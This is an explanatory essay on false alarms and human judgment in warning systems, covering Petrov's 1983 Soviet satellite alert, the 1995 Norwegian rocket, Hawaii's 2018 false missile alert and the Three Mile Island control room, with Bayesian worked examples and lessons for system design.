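If this explanation is right, the same sunlight caused all five missile reports, so they were not independent evidence. The reliability rating added little for a similar reason. Petrov recalled that a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks, but a rating calculated from a misleading signal can't show that the signal is misleading. The matching displays at NORAD in 1979 had the same weakness.

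Petrov was suspicious because the alert was so strong and clear. He doubted that a target could pass every check under those conditions. His reasoning was sound if he was right about the system, because the highest rating is a sign of a fault when real launches seldom receive it.

### Petrov's reasons as evidence

Petrov gave several other reasons for his decision. His training had taught him that an American first strike would be massive, and he thought nobody would start a war with five missiles. He also thought a sudden attack unlikely, even at such a tense time. The system was new and had known faults, and the observers had not confirmed the launches. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) supports his doubts about a new system, noting that false alarms are more common early in a warning system's operation.

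Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh an odd attack pattern:

odds after seeing the pattern = odds before × (chance of the pattern in a real attack / chance of the pattern in a false alarm)

The fraction is called a likelihood ratio. Suppose one real attack in 100 would first appear as a handful of missiles from one base, and half of all false alarms would look like this. The ratio is 0.01 divided by 0.5, or 1/50, so seeing this pattern divides the odds of an attack relative to a false alarm by 50.

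The table applies this to the earlier example of a severe crisis, in which a single alarm meant a 91% chance of attack. It assumes that a new sensor gives ten times as many false alarms as an established one. It also assumes that observers would miss one in five real launches and see nothing in almost every false alarm. All these figures are illustrative.

| Evidence considered so far | Odds of attack | Probability |
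|---|---|---|
| An alarm from an established sensor | 10:1 | 91% |
| The sensor is new | 1:1 | 50% |
| It reports only five missiles | 1:50 | 2% |
| Observers see no missiles | 1:250 | 0.4% |

The last step is valid only if the observers had a clear view. Petrov said they had registered no missiles, but Chatham House says bad weather prevented a visual check. If it did, their report was not evidence against an attack, and the probability stays at 2%.

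Petrov was much less confident than this. Thirty years later he put the odds at 50-50 and said he had never been sure. He may have thought an attack more likely to begin with, or given less weight to the small number of missiles.

### When a real attack looks unusual

An officer who reasons from the pattern relies on an assumption about how the enemy would attack. If one real attack in four would begin with a few missiles, the likelihood ratio rises from 1/50 to 1/2, and the probability in the third row of the table rises from 2% to 33%.

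Soviet officers had reasons to take a small attack seriously. Their leaders feared a "decapitating" strike, meant to destroy the leadership and its communications before it could order retaliation, and such a strike might not need hundreds of missiles. Oko also monitored only the missile fields on American territory. Its designers had left out submarine-launched missiles because they judged that these alone did not seriously threaten Soviet nuclear forces. Officers who saw five missiles from Montana therefore could not tell from Oko how many might be coming from the sea. An enemy who learned that Soviet officers dismissed small attacks could also have exploited this by launching one.

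The argument from the pattern also offers no protection against a false alarm that looks realistic, as NORAD's did in November 1979.

Podvig describes a similar Soviet case from 13 January 1978. While showing the system to a senior Communist Party official, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran the live computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff, the military's top command. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the missiles would have landed.

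### What Petrov did with the warning

Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm, but many retellings claim that he kept it to himself. The BBC's introduction to its interview with him says he decided not to report it, although in the interview he describes telephoning headquarters. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) says that he did not report an incoming attack, which is true but easy to misread as meaning that he reported nothing.

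| Detail | Versions | Better-supported version |
|---|---|---|
| Petrov's response | He "took no action" (Forden and colleagues); he refused to pass the alert to Moscow (Kimball); he telephoned to report a false alarm (Petrov, Podvig) | He telephoned |
| Whether the alarm also went up automatically | Possibly (Forden and colleagues); yes (Russia Matters, Podvig) | Probably yes |
| Other Oko satellites | Their readings matched the first warning (Chatham House); other accounts mention only one satellite | Probably one, since the reflection depended on its exact position |
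| Satellites in service | Nine (Forden and colleagues, Russia Matters); seven (Podvig) | Seven, since Podvig's study of their orbits shows that Oko first had nine in 1987 |
| Reason for the reprimand | Breaking protocol (Messmer); mistakes in the logbook (Petrov) | The logbook, at least officially |
| Date | July 1983 (a semi-official Russian history); September 1983 (all others) | September |

Petrov believed the investigators wanted a scapegoat. Rewarding him would have meant blaming others for the fault, probably including the influential scientists who had designed the system.

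### The claim that he saved the world

CNAS's *The critical human element in the machine age of warfare* (2017) makes the popular claim that an officer who simply trusted the system could have caused a worldwide nuclear war. Messmer also says that Petrov saved the world.

A confirmed warning would probably have been dangerous. The National Security Archive (2018) published a speech in which Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, said the agency's main objective was not to miss enemy preparations for a nuclear strike. By 1983 Andropov led the country, and documents in the same collection show that senior officials feared a Western first strike that year. On 1 September, Soviet air defences had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. Ground controllers had mistaken it for an American spy plane and ordered the pilot to fire even though he reported flashing lights. Petrov's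 superiors would have had only minutes to check a warning that carried the computer's highest rating and an officer's endorsement.

Podvig doubts that this would have led to war. The command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff were all above Petrov, and he is certain that one of them would have recognised the error. They could also have waited for the radars, which would have detected nothing. Even if everyone had believed the warning, he argues, the leaders would have issued only the preliminary command and waited for nuclear explosions before ordering a launch.

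How Soviet officers handled other errors supports him. False alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, and no one began the retaliation procedure after the 1978 alarm or another in March 1979. In the mid-1970s a fault sent about thirty command centres of the missile forces an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, and the rest recognised the order as a mistake. Podvig thinks operators' distrust of their equipment helped to prevent disaster, although it could also have led them to dismiss a real attack.

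But those incidents happened in calmer years, and written procedures can't show what frightened leaders would have done in 1983. A mistaken preliminary command would also have left fewer safeguards against a second error, because it would have authorised a reserve command post to order a launch if the post detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership.

Petrov's call is unlikely to have been all that prevented a war. It probably ended the alarm sooner and reduced a risk that was already small. His decision still took courage, because he could not know whether anyone else would catch the error, and Podvig gives him full credit for it. When TIME asked Petrov about his heroism in 2015, he answered, "Nonsense! I was just doing my job." Petrov thought that his colleagues, all professional soldiers, would have reported an attack. Researchers have since modelled an experiment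 on his position, but no experiment can establish what another officer would have done that night.

### The Norwegian rocket

On the morning of 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage Black Brant XII research rocket from Andøya, off Norway's north-west coast, to study the northern lights. It was much larger than anything launched from the site before. It flew north and, according to the US European Command (EUCOM), reached a height of 1,453 km. This brought it into view of the Russian early-warning radar at Olenegorsk, near the Norwegian border.

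In 1983 the satellite reported missiles that did not exist, whereas in 1995 the radar correctly detected a rocket and the error was in deciding what it was for. A second type of sensor would not have corrected that error, since an infrared satellite with a view of the launch would also have detected a rocket. Oko had nearly its full number of satellites by 1995, so officers could check whether missiles had left American silos. But they could not use it to rule out a submarine-launched missile, because Oko was not designed to detect one.

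Norway's notice could have settled the question, since it announced the planned launches and the areas of sea where ships should watch for falling debris. Podvig thinks it most likely never reached the radar's operators, and perhaps not the early-warning command centre either. NTI's *When Yeltsin Reached for the Nuclear Briefcase* similarly says that the message never made it up the chain of command. It is still unclear who failed to pass it on. Norway changed its notification procedures afterwards.

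### How far the alert went

In the usual version of the story, the alert reached President Boris Yeltsin. EUCOM says that Russia put its nuclear forces on alert and that officers brought Yeltsin the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear launch. NTI adds that Russian submarines "scrambled" and that Yeltsin decided to stand down because he did not believe the attack was real. Common Dreams' *How a Nuclear Near-Miss in '95 Would Be a Disaster Today* (2015) says that military leaders called Yeltsin and kept him informed until the rocket had passed its highest point.

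Yeltsin said the next day that he had used the briefcase to talk to his military leaders. Podvig doubts this. No well-informed source without a stake in the story has confirmed that anyone activated the briefcase that day, and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated it to Yeltsin the day after. Early news reports were unreliable too. Interfax reported that Russian missile defences had shot the rocket down, then withdrew the story about an hour later. Russia had no such defences in the region.

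Podvig (2004), in *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, wrote that the alarm seemed to have gone all the way up the chain of command before officers identified the rocket as harmless. By 2025 he would say only that word of the launch appeared to have reached some command centre in Moscow. It is therefore uncertain whether Yeltsin took part in any decision while the rocket was in flight.

### How dangerous the 1995 alert was

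The Russian military said that the system had worked exactly as intended, by stopping the alarm in time. Most foreign observers saw the incident as more evidence of the danger of accidental launch.

PONARS Eurasia's *Could Norway Trigger a Nuclear War?*, written when Norway was planning a similar launch, argues that the world barely escaped war in 1995 only if Russia had a "dead hand", a system that could launch missiles automatically after a warning. It finds little hard evidence for one. Podvig reports that Soviet planners discussed an automatic mode in the 1980s, but that it lacked support among the leadership and never went into operation. Even if Yeltsin and his commanders conferred, their next step would have been the preliminary command, and no account suggests they issued it.

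Common Dreams argues that political tension was very low in 1995 and that the same alert would be far more dangerous in a crisis. A simple calculation supports this and shows how much the lost notice mattered. Suppose a radar crew sees a single unfamiliar rocket that could be either an attack or a research flight, which would look the same on the screen. Without a notice, the crew puts the chance of such a research flight on any given day at 1 in 1,000. With a notice covering several possible dates, it puts the chance at 1 in 2.

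| Chance of attack that day | Probability of attack without the notice | Probability of attack with the notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (peacetime) | 1% | 0.002% |
| 1 in 100 (severe crisis) | 91% | 2% |

A crew that had not received the notice of the launch should still have concluded in peacetime that the rocket was almost certainly harmless, but in a severe crisis it would have had good reason to believe that an attack had begun.

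## The false missile alert in Hawaii in 2018

At 8:07 a.m. on Saturday 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a warning that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. Most radio and television stations broadcast a similar message. An officer at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (HI-EMA), which issues the state's public warnings, had sent the alert during an exercise. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones.

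In the Soviet and NORAD cases, people worked out that machines had wrongly reported an attack, but in Hawaii a person made the error and no sensor reported anything. Hawaii cannot detect a missile launch itself. According to a military statement in *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (2025), the Senate Commerce Committee's record of an April 2018 hearing, the state relies on notification from the federal emergency agency FEMA and from Pacific Command, the American military headquarters for the region. Pacific Command knew that there was no missile, but HI-EMA's software let an officer send an alert without confirmation from Pacific Command.

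### The drill

North Korea launched 15 missiles in 2017 and tested a nuclear weapon. Hawaiian officials estimated that a missile would take about 20 minutes to arrive and that the military would need five of those minutes to work out where it was heading. That left 15 minutes to warn the public, so HI-EMA practised for speed. In the state's own inquiry, *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018*, the retired general Oliveira (2018) counted 26 successful drills. Officers followed a checklist that involved taking a call from Pacific Command, sounding the sirens and sending the alert. In a drill they only pretended to sound the sirens, but they used the real alert software and were supposed to choose a test message from its menu.

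The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and phone networks, also investigated. Its attorney Wiley (2018) reported in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* that the night shift had already completed one drill without trouble. The night supervisor decided to run another, unannounced, while the day shift was taking over, because it would be hard to respond then. The day supervisor thought the drill was for the departing officers and was not in position to supervise the incoming ones.

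The night supervisor then telephoned the watch centre and played a recording that imitated a call from Pacific Command. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but the middle came from a live alert and included the words "this is not a drill". Wiley blamed the supervisor for departing from the agency's script. According to Oliveira, however, the supervisor recorded a script from the checklist manual. Oliveira recommended removing "this is not a drill" from the practice version. If Oliveira was right, the contradiction was part of the procedure and could have misled an officer on any shift.

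### A wrong click or a mistaken belief

HI-EMA first attributed the false alert to a slip. WRAL's *Man Who Sent Hawaii’s Missile False Alarm Is Reassigned, but Not Named* quotes the agency's spokesman saying that the employee had picked the wrong item from a menu. In a written statement, the employee said instead that he had heard "this is not a drill" but not "exercise", and that he sent the live alert on purpose because he believed the attack was real.

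He refused to speak to the FCC, so Wiley would not vouch for this but did point out that he had correctly remembered a phrase from the recording. The FCC accepted his account in its final report that April, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*.

The two explanations call for different safeguards. The software listed test and live messages in the same menu and showed the same confirmation prompt for both: "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" A prompt that named the live missile alert, as Oliveira recommended, might have stopped someone who had clicked the wrong line, but it would not have stopped someone who believed that a missile was coming, because he would have answered yes.

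A second person could have caught either error. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) testified for the FCC that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert, because only one officer had mistaken the drill for a real event. A second approval helps less when the same thing misleads both officers. Suppose each officer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of mistaking a drill for an attack. If their errors are independent, both would make the mistake in one of every million drills. If a tenth of the mistakes came from wording that fooled everyone, both would make it in about 1 in 10,000 drills. Requiring two approvals also makes it more likely that no alert is sent in a real attack. If each officer would independently withhold approval in 1% of real attacks, at least one would do so in about 2%.

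Colleagues had worried about the employee for more than ten years, and Oliveira found that he had confused drills with real events at least twice before. HI-EMA dismissed him, but it had known about these problems and still let him send a missile alert alone.

### How one click seemed to confirm itself

McGinnis explained that the emergency systems give phone companies and broadcasters no discretion to judge whether a message is wrong. The radio version of the alert even told listeners that Pacific Command had detected the threat.

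A military duty officer saw the alert on a phone and sounded the sirens at the Pearl Harbor base and at a naval communications site. He was supposed to check with another duty officer first. Colleen Hanabusa, who represented Hawaii in Congress, recalled a television banner that read "PACOM confirms", referring to the military's Pacific Command. Someone at Pearl Harbor who checked the phone alert against the radio and the sirens would have found that they agreed, but all three came from one click, just as NORAD's matching displays in 1979 came from one computer.

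Admiral Patrick Piercey, Pacific Command's director of operations, conceded that the duty officer had made the wrong decision. He was reluctant to promise that such a mistake would never happen again, because he needed officers who would act on their own initiative when events did not match the procedures.

### Thirty-eight minutes

The failure to correct the alert was separate from the failure to prevent it. The officers in the watch centre knew within about a minute that the alert had gone out and was false. The times below are Wiley's; some of Oliveira's differ by a minute or so.

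| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | The officer sends the live alert |
| 8:08 | His own phone sounds, the first sign in the watch centre that the public has been warned |
| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor that the alert is false |
| 8:10 | The agency confirms with Pacific Command that there is no missile, and informs the Honolulu police |
| 8:12 | The agency cancels the alert |
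| 8:20 | The agency posts on Twitter and Facebook that there is no threat |
| 8:24 | The governor, who had not known his Twitter password, repeats the message |
| 8:27 | Staff discuss sending a correction through the alert systems |
| 8:30 | They telephone FEMA, which agrees within 45 seconds on the type of message to use |
| 8:31 | An official starts to create the correction |
| 8:45 | The correction reaches phones, radio and television |

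The cancellation at 8:12 stopped the systems from sending the alert to any more phones, but it did not notify people who had already received it. Oliveira found that the officer who had sent the alert did not respond when a colleague told him to cancel it, and another colleague took over his mouse.

Gissing and Avci (2018), in *The Hawaii nuclear alert*, attribute the delay in correcting the alert to officials' belief that they needed federal approval. Oliveira agrees that this mistaken belief contributed, but the timeline suggests it was not the main cause. Staff began discussing a correction 19 minutes after their phones sounded, and took another 14 minutes to create and send it after FEMA agreed. The belief may have discouraged them from starting sooner, but the call to FEMA took very little time.

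*All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report* (Hara, 2018), a second state review, says the correction was delayed primarily because nobody had prepared one in advance. HI-EMA's planners had already noticed that the checklist needed an all-clear message. It also had no step for telling the agency's press officer. Calls from the public overwhelmed the phone lines, and *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (NPSTC, 2018) adds that no HI-EMA employee reported using the priority phone service available to them.

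The state estimated that a real missile would have landed at about 8:22. The agency first publicly denied the threat at 8:20, on social media, and sent a correction to phones at 8:45. Some people learned the truth sooner. Honolulu's mayor told Honolulu Civil Beat (*Saturday Morning Panic*, 2018) that police had confirmed the error within three minutes and begun announcing it through bullhorns.

### Designing a correction

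A correction has to reach the people who received the warning, preferably before they do something dangerous in response. The FCC therefore recommended that agencies write procedures for false alerts in advance and send corrections through the same systems as the original alert, with social media as a supplement. Social media alone was not enough in Hawaii. Researchers quoted in the University of California, Irvine's *Tweets show lingering fear after Hawaii’s false missile alert* found that some people did not know whether to believe the tweets correcting the alert.

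If corrections are easy to send, an officer could more easily send a false all-clear during a real attack. People would then leave shelter, which could be worse than having sent no warning. A correction therefore needs confirmation from whoever operates the sensors. In Hawaii the agency had this confirmation by 8:10, so a prepared message could have gone out about three minutes after the alert.

Three days later the Japanese broadcaster NHK sent its own false missile alert to users of its phone app, as CSIS's *False “Inbound Missile” Alerts in Hawaii and Japan* recounts. NHK corrected it within about five minutes.

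HI-EMA and Pacific Command made these changes after the alert:

| Weakness | Change |
|---|---|
| One officer could send a missile alert | Two officers must approve every alert and test |
| The drill ran without proper supervision | Supervisors receive advance notice and must oversee drills |
| Test and live messages looked alike | The software shows them in different colours |
| No correction was ready | The agency has templates for correcting a false alert |
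| Pacific Command's operations centre did not receive the alert directly | The agency's alerts now go to the centre by email |
| Pacific Command had to telephone HI-EMA separately to confirm a launch | HI-EMA joined the military's classified conference call on missile launches |

The state also suspended its missile drills and appointed a new administrator. The FCC began requiring broadcasters and other participants to report a false alert within 24 hours of learning they had sent it, according to NPSTC's *FCC Seeks to Improve Reliability of Emergency Alerts*.

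Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii wanted to go further and give the federal government primary responsibility for missile alerts, since it would know first. Hanabusa argued similarly that every extra person in the chain is another possible source of error. Piercey replied that existing agencies already had the authority to warn the public. Schatz's proposal would have removed the weakness that HI-EMA exposed, though NORAD's alarms had shown that organisations with direct access to sensors can also mistake test data for an attack.

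A false alert in January 2025 had a different cause. During the Los Angeles wildfires, the county sent an evacuation warning meant for one area to nearly ten million people, and took about 20 minutes to send a correction. An investigation by the office of California congressman Robert Garcia found that staff had marked the right area but that the location data had not reached the federal alert system, probably because of a network fault. A second officer checking the message on the county's screen might not have noticed anything wrong.

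### How residents responded

Researchers found a more mixed response in Hawaii than the widespread panic that officials described. Gissing and Avci analysed media interviews with 207 people who had received the warning and classed 136 (66%) as taking protective action, though this included telephoning relatives. Only 43 described trying to shelter in the building they were already in. Sixteen did nothing, four of them because they had heard no sirens. Thirty-six said they had believed the alert because of the tension with North Korea. Officers are more inclined to believe an alarm in a crisis for the same reason.

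*Death was not in the agenda for the day* (DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues, 2019) reports that most survey respondents looked for more information instead of taking shelter immediately. Journalists may have preferred to interview people with dramatic stories, which could explain why Gissing and Avci found so many people taking action. Neither the survey respondents nor the people journalists interviewed were a random sample of the population, so the percentages may not hold for Hawaii as a whole.

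The Irvine researchers analysed 1.2 million tweets by 14,830 people, from six weeks before the alert to 18 days after it. Expressions of anxiety rose by 3.4% every 15 minutes until the correction, and some people remained more anxious than usual for at least two days afterwards. *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions* (Murthy, Krishna and colleagues, 2019) compared tweets from the 38 minutes before the correction with those from the 38 minutes after it. Mistrust of the authorities became a theme only after the correction, when some people asked how they could believe the next alert.

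### Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

False alarms may make people less likely to respond to later warnings, which is known as the "cry wolf" effect. Tornado warnings are the best way to study it, because the United States issues many of them and about three-quarters are false alarms.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) tested whether American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed or injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. After adjusting for other differences, a one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor et al., 2015) also found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action.

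Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found no such effect in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, which used four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. A county's actual share of false alarms did not predict whether residents took protective action, and it was unrelated to residents' estimates of that share. Residents who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to protect themselves.

In a laboratory experiment reported in LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), participants decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer that gave some groups more false alarms than others. Both very high and very low rates of false alarms led to worse decisions, and slightly reducing the rate made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved both decisions and compliance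 with the advice.

The casualty study measured the most important outcome, but areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier. The surveys relied on people's own accounts of what they did, and the laboratory participants had far less at stake than people facing a tornado. Together, the studies suggest that frequent false alarms can do harm, but that small changes in their number have little effect.

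None of them tested the effect of a single false warning of a nuclear attack. DeYoung told the University of Georgia's *Don't panic* that false alarms generally do not cause people to disregard later ones, but her respondents in Hawaii said they would trust a future tsunami warning more than a future missile warning. The distinction was reasonable because the false alert was evidence about the missile procedure in particular.

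Lower trust need not change what people do. Let p be the probability that a warning is true, C the cost of taking shelter and L the harm that shelter would prevent in a real attack. Taking shelter is worthwhile if:

p × L > C

If L is 1,000 times C, a person should take shelter whenever p is above 0.1%. Even if a false alarm lowered p from 50% to 10%, a large loss of trust, sheltering would still be the right choice. But this only applies to people who receive the warning. Americans can switch off every kind of emergency alert on their phones except those from the president, and after the false evacuation warnings in 2025, Los Angeles County's emergency director pleaded with residents not to turn alerts off.

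## The Three Mile Island accident and the control room alarms

Unlike the false attack warnings in the earlier cases, the danger at Three Mile Island was real, but the people in the control room did not recognise it for more than two hours despite many signs. On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the station's second reactor, near Middletown, Pennsylvania. More than a third of the cooling water escaped and part of the core melted. The accident was the most serious in the history of American commercial nuclear power, though the small radioactive releases had no detectable effect on anyone's health, according to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors.

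### How a pressurised water reactor is cooled

A pressurised water reactor has two separate circuits of water. Pumps push the first circuit's water through the reactor core, where nuclear fission heats it to around 300 °C. A pressure of about 150 bar, or 150 times atmospheric pressure, keeps it liquid. The hot water then flows through the steam generators, where it boils the water of the second circuit. This steam drives the turbine, condenses, and returns to the steam generators as "feedwater".

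After fission stops, radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay and give off heat. Just after a shutdown, this heat is about 6% of what the reactor was producing before. At Three Mile Island that was roughly 160 megawatts, so the core still needed a steady flow of water.

A tank called the pressuriser controls the pressure in the first circuit. It holds water under a cushion of steam, which absorbs changes in volume because it can be compressed. If water fills the tank, the system has "gone solid", and a small temperature change can cause a damaging jump in pressure. A relief valve at the top of the tank opens when the pressure gets too high. If it fails to close, operators can shut the block valve, a second valve on the same pipe.

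Two facts about this arrangement explain much of the accident. The station had no gauge for the water level in the reactor, so operators judged how much water the circuit held by the level in the pressuriser. Hot water also boils if its pressure falls far enough, which at 300 °C means below about 86 bar.

### The morning of 28 March

The reactor was running at 97% of full power when its feedwater pumps stopped shortly after 4 a.m., probably because water had leaked into the compressed-air lines that operated some of the valves. Such leaks had happened at least twice before.

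| Time after the first pump stopped | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds | The turbine shuts down automatically |
| 8 seconds | The reactor shuts down automatically; the relief valve has already opened, as designed |
| 13 seconds | The relief valve should close but sticks open |
| 14 seconds | An operator sees that the emergency feedwater pumps are running, but not that closed valves are blocking their pipes |
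| 1 minute 45 seconds | The steam generators boil dry |
| 2 minutes | High-pressure injection, an emergency cooling system, starts automatically and adds about 3,800 litres of water a minute |
| About 4½ minutes | Operators stop one injection pump and cut the other to less than 380 litres a minute |
| 5½ minutes | Water in the first circuit begins to boil |
| 8 minutes | An operator finds the closed feedwater valves and opens them |
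| 11 minutes | An alarm indicates high water in the sump, the drain at the bottom of the containment building |
| 1 hour 13 minutes | Operators shut down two of the four main coolant pumps, and the other two 27 minutes later |
| About 2 hours 15 minutes | The water is now below the top of the core |
| 2 hours 22 minutes | Operators close the block valve, which stops the leak |
| About 3 hours 20 minutes | Operators restart strong injection, but only for 18 minutes |

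The operators' decision to cut the flow from the injection pumps at four and a half minutes turned a fault into an accident. In the first 100 minutes the circuit lost about 121,000 litres, or some 1,200 litres a minute on average. The pumps had been adding about three times that before the cut, but afterwards they replaced less than a third of the loss.

It is unclear who thought of closing the block valve. Leland Rogers, who represented the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, asked about it in a conference call at around 6 a.m. Edward Frederick, one of the operators, testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested it, but also that the crew closed the valve because they could think of nothing else to try. If Rogers or the supervisor prompted the decision, the crew needed someone who had not spent two hours working from the same mistaken idea.

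### Why the crew's decisions made sense to them

The operators' first mistaken belief was that the relief valve had closed. A light on the panel went out when the valve should have closed, and they took this to mean that it had. *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, from the industry's trade association, NEI, says that the instruments indicated a closed valve. But the light was wired to the electric power that opened the valve, so it showed only that the power was off.

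The light was therefore no evidence about whether the valve had stuck, because it would have gone out in either case (a likelihood ratio of 1). If such a valve sticks open once in every 50 openings, the chance that it was open was 2% before anyone looked at the light and still 2% afterwards. If a sensor on the valve itself that was right 99% of the time had indicated "open", that chance would have risen to about 67%.

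The temperature of the drain pipe below the valve was a better clue. One emergency procedure treated 93 °C as a sign of an open valve, and the pipe reached 141 °C. However, the station had been operating for some time with a slightly leaking valve, which kept the pipe hot. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, remembered earlier readings of around 93 °C and expected the pipe to stay hot for a while after the valve had opened normally, so the high temperature was easy to explain away.

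The rising level in the pressuriser misled the crew most. In most leaks the pressure and the level fall together. But this leak was at the top of the pressuriser, and as the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the circuit boiled. The steam took up more room than the water it replaced and pushed the remaining water up into the pressuriser. The gauge correctly showed a high level while the reactor was losing water. Frederick concluded that the injection pumps were adding too much and would soon make the system go solid, which his training had taught him to prevent.

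In an April 1979 bulletin, the NRC listed this misleading level among six possible human, design and mechanical failures behind the accident, along with the stuck relief valve and the closed valves in the emergency feedwater system. The closed valves kept feedwater out for eight minutes, which had no significant effect on the outcome but gave the crew another problem to solve while the important one got worse.

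The coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam mixed with water. The operators had been trained to protect the pumps, so they turned them off, which ended the forced flow through the core. Each of their decisions protected equipment from a danger they had learned to fear but left the core hotter.

The operators were on the loop for emergency injection: it started automatically, and they could override it. They mistakenly did so, whereas Petrov, who also doubted a machine, was right to distrust its output. Operators still need to be able to stop injection, because it can also start when the reactor has enough water. The NRC limited this discretion without removing it, telling operators of similar reactors to leave injection running until the water was a fixed margin below its boiling point.

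### A hundred alarms

About a hundred alarms went off within minutes. Craig Faust, the other operator at the panel, later said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away, because "it wasn't giving us any useful information".

Bayes' rule shows why so many alarms could be so little help. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 1% chance of a leak before looking at the panel. An alarm that sounds in 95% of leaks and 90% of ordinary shutdowns leaves that chance at about 1%. An alarm for water in the sump might sound in 90% of leaks but only 1% of ordinary shutdowns, which would raise the chance to 48%. Most of the alarms at Three Mile Island were of the first kind, and the sump alarm came eleven minutes into the accident, when the crew already had many others to deal with.

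Operators also need time to sort the alarms. Reading 100 alarms at ten seconds each takes nearly 17 minutes, and the reactor's cooling water was boiling after five and a half minutes.

A computer printed the alarms in order, which should have helped the crew reconstruct events. The printer fell more than two and a half hours behind, and it once jammed and lost part of the record. A modest overload is enough to cause such a delay. If alarms arrive twice as fast as they can be printed, an alarm that arrives after one hour will be printed after two. Some of the instruments that would have revealed the leak, including those for the tank that collected water from the relief valve, were on the back of the control panel.

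### The warning from Davis-Besse

Almost the same thing had happened eighteen months earlier, on 24 September 1977, at Davis-Besse, an Ohio power station with a similar Babcock & Wilcox reactor. Feedwater stopped, the relief valve opened and stuck open, and the operators shut off high-pressure injection as the pressuriser filled.

Mike Derivan was the shift supervisor that day. His paper *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* describes the first 20 minutes at the two stations as virtually identical. Derivan then worked out what was wrong, and the crew stopped the leak. They were also luckier, because their reactor had been running at only 9% of full power and had much less heat to remove. Even after they understood why the level was so high, they were reluctant to turn injection back on.

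All five licensed operators involved at Davis-Besse went along with shutting it off. If each had independently had a one-in-ten chance of making this mistake, all five would have made it together only once in 100,000 such events. Crew members influence one another, so this figure overstates how unlikely the shared mistake was. But about a dozen operators at two stations did the same thing because of their training, which made this a common-cause failure.

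According to Derivan, B&W taught operators never to let injection make the system go solid, and failed those who broke this rule in its certification exam. The rule worked for leaks from the parts of the circuit that held water. But B&W did not understand how the reactor would behave if steam leaked from the top of the pressuriser, so its training left this case out.

On 1 November 1977 Kelly, an engineer at B&W, wrote a memo about the Davis-Besse event, pointing out that the operators had stopped injection without regard to pressure. He suggested guidelines and asked colleagues for their thoughts, but did not explain that the level had risen because water was boiling. Another engineer, Walters, replied nine days later that the operators had responded correctly according to their training. He assumed that pressure and level would move in the same direction during a leak, which the event had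 disproved.

The following February a third B&W engineer, Bert Dunn, warned more forcefully that the same event at full power could have uncovered the core. B&W was still discussing his proposed instructions when the accident happened. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, had also worked out that the pressuriser level could mislead operators in a small leak. B&W received his analysis in 1978, but nobody had turned it into an instruction for control rooms either.

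Davis-Besse's own report on the event left out the most useful lesson, that shutting off injection was an error. NRC regional staff objected to the omission. The report's main author had been in the control room, had the same training as the operators, and did not believe that shutting off injection was a mistake.

People still dispute how much blame the Three Mile Island crew deserves. The Kemeny Commission, which President Carter appointed to investigate, listed operator error as a fundamental cause and treated training and the missed warning as contributing factors. Derivan thinks this reverses the order, because the operators did what their training told them to do. He suspects that investigators avoided the point because of a coming lawsuit against B&W, but he admits this is speculation. He also has an interest in defending a decision that his own crew made. Still, the Davis-Besse event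 supports his main argument, because it shows the mistake was predictable from the training alone. The operators did miss other signs, such as the water in the sump, but their training had prepared them badly for those too. The sociologist Charles Perrow concluded more broadly that some technologies are so complex that accidents in them are "normal".

### Repairs to the control room and the training

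The NRC required a direct indication of whether relief valves were open, either from a sensor on the valve or from measured flow in the pipe below it. It also required instruments showing how far the reactor's water was from boiling. The crew at Three Mile Island had temperature and pressure readings, but they had to look up the boiling point and compare it with the water temperature themselves.

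Emergency procedures changed more fundamentally. The old ones were based on events. An operator first diagnosed the fault, such as a broken pipe, and then followed the instructions for it, so a crew with the wrong diagnosis would carry out the wrong procedure. With symptom-based procedures, operators start by checking the conditions that keep the core safe, such as whether fission has stopped, whether the water is safely below its boiling point, and whether the steam generators can remove heat. Each bad reading leads to an action. At Three Mile Island, such a procedure would have required the crew to keep injecting water because the water was close to boiling, whatever they believed about the relief valve. They would still have needed a diagnosis to stop the leak, but they could have kept the core covered while they worked it out.

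Simulators also had to change. The crew had trained on a B&W simulator that could not reproduce the conditions of the accident. The NRC later required training on simulators that match the operators' own control room. Such training helps only if the simulated physics is right. Derivan compares his training to a driving simulator that rewards people for steering the wrong way on ice, which would make them worse drivers the more they used it.

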